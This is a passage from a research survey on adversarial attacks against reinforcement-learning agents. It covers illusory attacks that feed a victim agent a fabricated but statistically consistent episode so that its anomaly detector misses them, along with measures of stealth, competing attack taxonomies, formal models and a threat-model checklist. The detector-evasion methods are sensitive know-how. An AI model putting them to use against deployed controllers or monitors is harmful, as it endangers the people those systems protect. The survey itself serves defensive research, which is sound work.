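In longer tasks, a perfect attack shows the victim an entirely simulated episode. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the adversary begins by showing the mirror image of the true starting position. It then calculates how the mirrored cart and pole would respond to each of the victim's actions, and shows the victim the result. The real pole falls because the victim is balancing the simulated one. The victim has no statistical evidence of an attack, since mirrored starts are as likely as true ones.

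Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained $\epsilon$-illusory adversaries by reinforcement learning. The training adds a penalty for detectability to the return that the adversary minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}[G_0] + \lambda\,\big(D_{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_\nu) - \epsilon\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the attack is too detectable and falls when the attack is less detectable than it needs to be. The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward detectability, so the sign here follows the paper's explanation instead. In practice, the squared distance between each false observation and the one the dynamics predict from the previous false observation replaces the divergence. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the definition and not directly to the trained adversaries.

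Researchers tested conventional and $\epsilon$-illusory attacks on CartPole, a pendulum and two simulated robots. The victims had a detector that learned normal dynamics, added up signs of anomalies over time, and raised a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. With a perturbation limit of 0.2 on rescaled observations, the detector caught nearly all the conventional attacks, including a learned attack of the SA-RL type, but very few $\epsilon$-illusory ones. Without a detector, the conventional attacks did more harm than the illusory ones. When the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure, the illusory attacks did the most harm on average.

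The comparison favours the illusory attacks in one respect, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ to the sensitivity of this detector in each environment. An adversary who didn't know the victim's detector would have to guess a suitable $\epsilon$.

They also showed short videos of CartPole and the pendulum to ten people. Each person first watched a normal episode and then judged whether the system in other videos was the same. Participants usually recognised conventional attacks as suspicious, but they accepted videos of $\epsilon$-illusory attacks about as often as normal videos. The difference was not statistically significant, although with ten people a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

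### Stealth depends on the observer

A norm bound is easy to compute, can represent a sensor's margin of error, and gives a defender the size of change the policy must tolerate. As a measure of stealth, it indicates only whether someone comparing the altered observation with the true one would see a difference. The victim can't make that comparison because it never receives the true observation.

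Other researchers have proposed measures that suit other observers. Sun and colleagues, in their 2025 work on SHIFT, distinguish an observation that fits what the victim has already seen from one that stays close to the truth. They call a run of false observations faithful if its total distance from the true states over the last $k$ steps is small:

$$\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \lVert o_i - s_i \rVert_2 \le \delta_2$$

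A fabricated sequence of observations can fit the history perfectly and still fail this test. This failure matters if the victim has another source of information, such as a passenger in the vehicle it controls who can look out of the window.

An observer may also watch the victim's actions. In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) propose an "action consistency ratio" as a measure of stealth. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports both the largest change to an observation and how well a detector of abnormal actions recognises the attack. In its tests on teams, a rival method, MASafe, did nearly as much damage as the paper's own attack but was the easiest to detect. The paper attributes this to MASafe perturbing every agent, so the number of agents attacked can make an attack visible even if each perturbation is small.

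*CIVA* (2026) uses as a baseline a simplified illusory attack that penalizes the distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean frame. This distance is much easier to compute than a divergence between whole trajectories. But if a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, a single predicted frame can't represent both outcomes, so the penalty may be high even when the altered frame is believable.

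The number of attacked steps is also a doubtful measure. Lin and colleagues and the 2020 paper on critical points argue that attacking fewer steps helps avoid detection, but neither tested its attacks against a detector. A model of the dynamics might well flag a single false frame between two true ones. A perfect illusory attack, by contrast, usually has to continue at every step, because one true observation could expose the false ones before it. An adversary may therefore have to choose between acting rarely and keeping the victim's observations consistent.

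An adversary that acts rarely can still succeed if the damage comes quickly. In the TORCS experiments, the adversary looked only three steps ahead for the effect of one wrong command. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have about 0.3 seconds to notice such an attack and recover. A detector that waits for evidence to accumulate might not raise the alarm until after the crash.

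## Where the taxonomies disagree, and what classification is good for

In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a robot blocker learned to win by lying contorted on the ground until the runner fell over. Three surveys put this attack in three different classes. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) classifies it as an attack on the state space. Schott and colleagues classify it as an attack on the environment's dynamics, and Standen and colleagues put it in a separate class for opponents that use only legal moves. The researchers agree about what the blocker does but classify it differently because they started from different questions.

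### Six schemes and four attacks

Behzadan and Munir first divide attacks into test-time and training-time ones, then into white-box and black-box, and then by whether the adversary alters an observation, the state or the reward. Xiao and colleagues first divide attacks by whether the adversary perturbs the observations, actions or dynamics of the Markov decision process (MDP). They then consider the adversary's knowledge, followed by practical properties such as whether the attack runs in real time and whether it is physically feasible.

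Ilahi and colleagues divide attacks by four parts of the learning system: state, action, reward and model. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents its framework as new, but its four main classes are the same. Execution-time attacks are spread unevenly across these classes. A fixed policy usually doesn't use rewards, and the model class mostly covers changes to the network itself and theft of the policy, which doesn't alter what the victim does. Most other attacks fall into the state class. Wu and colleagues mark 14 of the 24 works in their summary as attacks on the state, and these range from pixel perturbations to tampering with training environments.

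Schott and colleagues first classify attacks by whether they alter the victim's observations or the dynamics of its environment. They then divide attacks by objective (an immediate change in the victim's decisions, or a long-term effect on reward) and by method (a fresh optimisation at each step, or a learned adversary). Standen and colleagues classify attacks by what the adversary acts through.

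The table places four attacks in each scheme. Italics mark my-own-reading cases no scheme's authors discuss directly, where the placement follows from their definitions.

| Scheme | First question | Pixel perturbation | Patch on a real object | Altered message | Adversarial opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | When does it happen? | Test-time, observation | *Test-time, state* | *Test-time, observation* | *Test-time, state* |
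| Xiao and colleagues | Which MDP component changes? | Observation | Observation | *Observation* | *Dynamics* |
| Ilahi and colleagues | Which part of the learning system? | State (observations) | *State (environment)* | *State (observations)* | State (environment) |
| Schott and colleagues | Observations or dynamics? | Observation | *Observation* | *Observation* | Dynamics |
| Wu and colleagues | Which part of the learning system? | State (observations) | *State (environment)* | *State (observations)* | *State (environment)* |
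| Standen and colleagues | What does the adversary act through? | Observation perturbation | Observation perturbation (patch) | Communication perturbation | Natural adversarial examples |

The entry for opponents in the first row is the least certain. Behzadan and Munir treat competition between learning agents as a neighbouring field, although they accept that it can describe some security problems.

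### Why one attack lands in several classes

Schott and colleagues have a good mathematical reason to file opponents under dynamics. Earlier, a frozen victim became part of the adversary's environment. The same calculation works the other way round. If the adversary $\alpha$ follows the policy $\pi_\alpha$, the victim $\nu$ faces the transition probabilities

$$T_\nu(s' \mid s, a_\nu) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\nu, a_\alpha)$$

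A new opponent changes $T_\nu$, just as a slippery floor would, but the formula leaves out the access each attack requires. An adversary needs access to the floor to make it slippery, but can attack as an opponent just by playing the game.

The formula also captures little about why the victim fails. The first blocker won by influencing what the runner saw, and its successor won by physically tripping the runner. Both used legal moves, so they share an attack vector, but they call for different defences.

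Patches are ambiguous because "the state" may or may not include how things look. A sticker on a stop sign changes the world, so it counts as an attack on the environment under Ilahi and colleagues' taxonomy, but it fits Schott and colleagues' observation class because it doesn't change how the car moves. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish patches from pixel perturbations: an attacker can print a patch and needs no access to the sensors.

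A message is an action for the agent that sends it and an observation for the agent that receives it. Standen and colleagues acknowledge that their communication class overlaps with both, but keep it because it highlights problems specific to teams. The point at which the adversary intervenes also matters in practice. Suppose a car broadcasts to five others that a cyclist is entering a junction. If the adversary alters the message as it leaves the sender, all five cars receive the same false report. If it alters only what one car receives, the other four still get the correct report, and the fifth could discover the attack by checking with one of them.

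A single break-in can also allow attacks in two classes. Xiao and colleagues mention wireless links that carry images from a robot to a computer, and others that carry commands to the robot's motors. If one link carries both, an attacker who controls it can alter observations or actions.

The surveys also differ on individual papers:

- Xiao and colleagues list their "online sequential" attacks, which reuse information from earlier frames, as attacks on observations. Ilahi and colleagues describe them as attacks on the environment.
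- Wu and colleagues discuss an attack on teams called AMCA under the action space. It works by altering observations, but begins by choosing the worst joint action for the team.
- They put an attack that imitates the victim's policy in the model class. Schott and colleagues treat the same attack as a way to use gradient attacks without access to the victim's network.
- They mark the action attacks of Lee and colleagues as black-box attacks at training time. This looks like a mistake, since those attacks use a copy of the trained victim's network, and the other two surveys class them as white-box.

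Anyone who uses such surveys to count how often researchers have studied a kind of attack should therefore check where each survey puts the borderline cases.

### Models that hold several attacks at once

Standen and colleagues checked eight existing formal models to see which of their five attack vectors each could represent. The state-adversarial MDP covers only observation perturbations, and the two action-robust MDPs cover only action perturbations. Stochastic games cover opponents and false messages, because both are ordinary moves by another player. By their assessment, none of the models covers altered messages.

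In the 2023 preprint they therefore proposed two new models. Both extend the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), in which several agents each have their own actions, observations and rewards. In the observation-adversarial POSG, agent $i$ receives

$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \nu_i\big(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

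The function $\nu_i$ produces the false observation, $\Delta_i$ is the magnitude, and $\Sigma_i(s)$ is the scope. The tempo function $\Theta_i$ triggers an attack in state $s$ if its value is at most $\alpha$. To represent an altered message, one includes messages in the observation and lets $\Sigma_i$ select only those entries. The action-robust POSG changes each agent's action in a similar way.

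Either model can describe an opponent who also tampers with messages, but neither combines observation and action perturbations. Standen and colleagues see no need to combine them, since a false observation serves only to change the action, which an action attack does directly. Later in the same preprint, they suggest that an adversary who used both might succeed with smaller changes to each.

A simple example supports the later suggestion. Suppose a car hits the barrier if its steering is off by 0.15. A false observation can shift the steering the policy chooses by at most 0.1. A second attack can alter the command between the policy and the wheels, but a safety mechanism there blocks any change larger than 0.1. Neither attack can cause the crash alone, but together they can shift the steering by 0.2. The 2025 version of the survey presents an adversarial partially observable stochastic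 game.

The meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues lets the adversary combine attacks at all four stages of a time step. It has only one victim, so it doesn't describe a team whose members exchange messages. It also shows that Standen and colleagues are too strict in marking the ordinary MDP as unable to represent any attack. An MDP has no second player, but it can describe the adversary's whole problem once the victim's policy is fixed.

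### Which gaps have closed

Standen and colleagues also used their scheme to look for attacks that nobody had studied. They listed white-box attacks that use false messages, and attacks that alter messages to cause any change in behaviour, a chosen action or a chosen state. They also listed attacks in which an opponent tries to bring about a chosen action or state.

Some of these gaps were smaller than they seemed. The survey's own table of opponent attacks includes a black-box failure search with a state-based objective. It also lists Tu and colleagues' attack on messages as untargeted, although the victims recognise objects rather than act over time.

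*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) has since filled two of the gaps with its untargeted and maximum losses. It also tested RIAL teams, whose messages are made of a few fixed symbols. The survey had called the robustness of such messages unclear.

The survey also called for attacks that switch between team members during an episode. The 2026 attack does this, and according to Wu and colleagues, AMCA can change its targets without retraining. Neither attack is designed to bring a team to a chosen state. The 2026 attack comes close to a white-box attack with false messages, but its altered messages still seem to come from a trusted sender.

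### Does robustness carry over?

There is little direct evidence on whether protecting an agent against one kind of attack makes it safer against others. Three tables in the 2023 survey show which attack vector each defence counters, and each of the 23 entries lists exactly one. Standen and colleagues therefore complain that researchers often test a defence only against the attack it was designed for.

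For a victim without memory, part of the answer follows from the definitions. Suppose an observation attack changes the victim's action probabilities in some state from $p$ to $q$. An adversary who can see and override the chosen action can produce the same behaviour. It lets action $a$ stand with probability $\min(1, q(a)/p(a))$, and otherwise substitutes one of the actions that the observation attack makes more likely. The share of actions it has to replace is

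$$\sum_a \max\big(0,\ p(a) - q(a)\big) = D_{TV}(p, q)$$

In an earlier example, a false image lowered a car's probability of braking from 0.7 to 0.4 and raised its probability of accelerating from 0.1 to 0.4, while the probability of holding its speed stayed at 0.2. The action adversary gets the same probabilities by changing three sevenths of the braking commands to acceleration, which affects 30% of all decisions.

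So if such an agent can cope with any five overridden actions in an episode, it can also cope with any five false observations, however large. The converse is false, because a network's output may stay the same under every small perturbation of its input even though its policy has never learned to recover from a wrong action.

In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary takes over at random, without first seeing the chosen action. It would need a takeover probability of at least $1 - 0.4/0.7 \approx 0.43$ to reproduce the false image's effect. A guarantee for a takeover probability of 0.3 therefore wouldn't cover this observation attack, even though the attack changes only 30% of decisions. The argument also fails for a victim with memory.

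Action attacks are in turn a special case of altered dynamics, so a guarantee against a wide enough range of dynamics would cover all three. But such a guarantee can be worthless because, as Schott and colleagues warn, training against an extremely large range ends with a policy that gives every action the same probability.

The experimental evidence is mixed. The robots that Tessler and colleagues trained against action perturbations usually also coped better with unfamiliar body masses. This is some evidence that robustness to action perturbations carries over to changes in dynamics, at least accidental ones. In McMahan and colleagues' grid world, however, moving the agent did so much less harm than altering its observations that testing only the first attack would not have revealed the agent's vulnerability to the second.

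Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another in the same class. For example, the simulated ant withstood one observation attack, SA-RL, but not another, PA-AD, so saying that it "resists observation attacks" would have been misleading.

Surveys also disagree about how to read the evidence. Standen and colleagues cite Kos and Song for the claim that adversarial training protects an agent only against the attack used in training. Ilahi and colleagues cite the same work as showing that retraining improved resilience to both FGSM and random perturbations. Even the more favourable reading covers only two ways of altering an image, not attacks involving actions or opponents.

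Some defenses might help against several kinds of attack. Schott and colleagues point out that a network with a memory depends less on any single false frame and can detect changed dynamics. Standen and colleagues suggest training agents to recover from bad actions, whatever caused them. The calculation above supports this suggestion for agents without memory.

The attack vector also affects how hard it is to compute a good defence. McMahan and colleagues' NP-hardness result applies when the adversary can alter observations. When the adversary can't, their method efficiently computes the best defence among policies that depend only on the current situation.

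### What a threat model should state

Demontis and colleagues designed their scheme to help developers choose a defence for a particular system and threat, which they say the scheme of Ilahi and colleagues doesn't allow. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by whether the attack uses another agent. That agent might be a surrogate of the victim, a participant in the environment, or a helper outside it. This scheme treats an adversarial opponent as one of the attacker's resources, so nobody has to decide whether it belongs under observations or dynamics.

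They also list what an attacker may know: the training data, the observations, the learning algorithm, the policy, the victim's actions and the reward. An attacker may learn all of this a few seconds late, after the situation has changed. Schott and colleagues count surrogates as a black-box method, whereas Demontis and colleagues call an attacker who trains one "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for one who knows nothing about the system.

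Behzadan and Munir also distinguish knowledge of the agent from knowledge of the environment. An attacker may know the rules of Pong perfectly but see the victim's moves only occasionally, which makes it hard to plan ahead.

A taxonomy can easily leave out how much computation and environment interaction an attack needs. Schott and colleagues count these separately for preparing an attack and for carrying it out, using environment steps and forward and backward passes through a network. An attack that takes a single gradient step needs no preparation, but it uses one forward and one backward pass each time. A learned adversary needs long training, but then uses only one forward pass per environment step.

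The table combines these items with others that affected the results of the attacks described so far. In the example, an attacker delays a self-driving car by altering the messages it receives.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its memory, any randomness in its actions, and whether it still learns | One car in a team of five, with a short memory and a policy fixed until the next software update |
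| Access | The attack vector and the exact point of intervention | The car's radio receiver, so the other four cars get the true message |
| Order of events | What the adversary sees before it acts | The true message, but not the car's next action |
| Permitted changes | Magnitude, scope and any rules the result must obey | One message per step, replaced by any valid message |
| Tempo | When the adversary may act, and any limit on the whole episode | At most 5 of 400 steps |
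| Knowledge of the victim | Each item separately, including the right to query | The architecture and past actions, but not the parameters |
| Knowledge of the environment | What the adversary observes, how accurately and how late | A map, and the positions of nearby cars two seconds late |
| Objective | A formula, based on true rewards if it uses rewards | The latest possible arrival without a collision |
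| Preparation | Simulator steps, queries, recordings and computing time | 100,000 simulated steps and no queries |
| Cost during the attack | Computation for each perturbation and the time available | 2 milliseconds out of 100 |
| Observer | Who might notice, and what they can compare | Teammates that compare messages once a second |
| Defence | Whether the adversary may adapt to it after it is in place | The attacker trains against the final version of the defence |
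| Measurement | The outcome measured and the baselines | Delay compared with no attack and with random valid messages |
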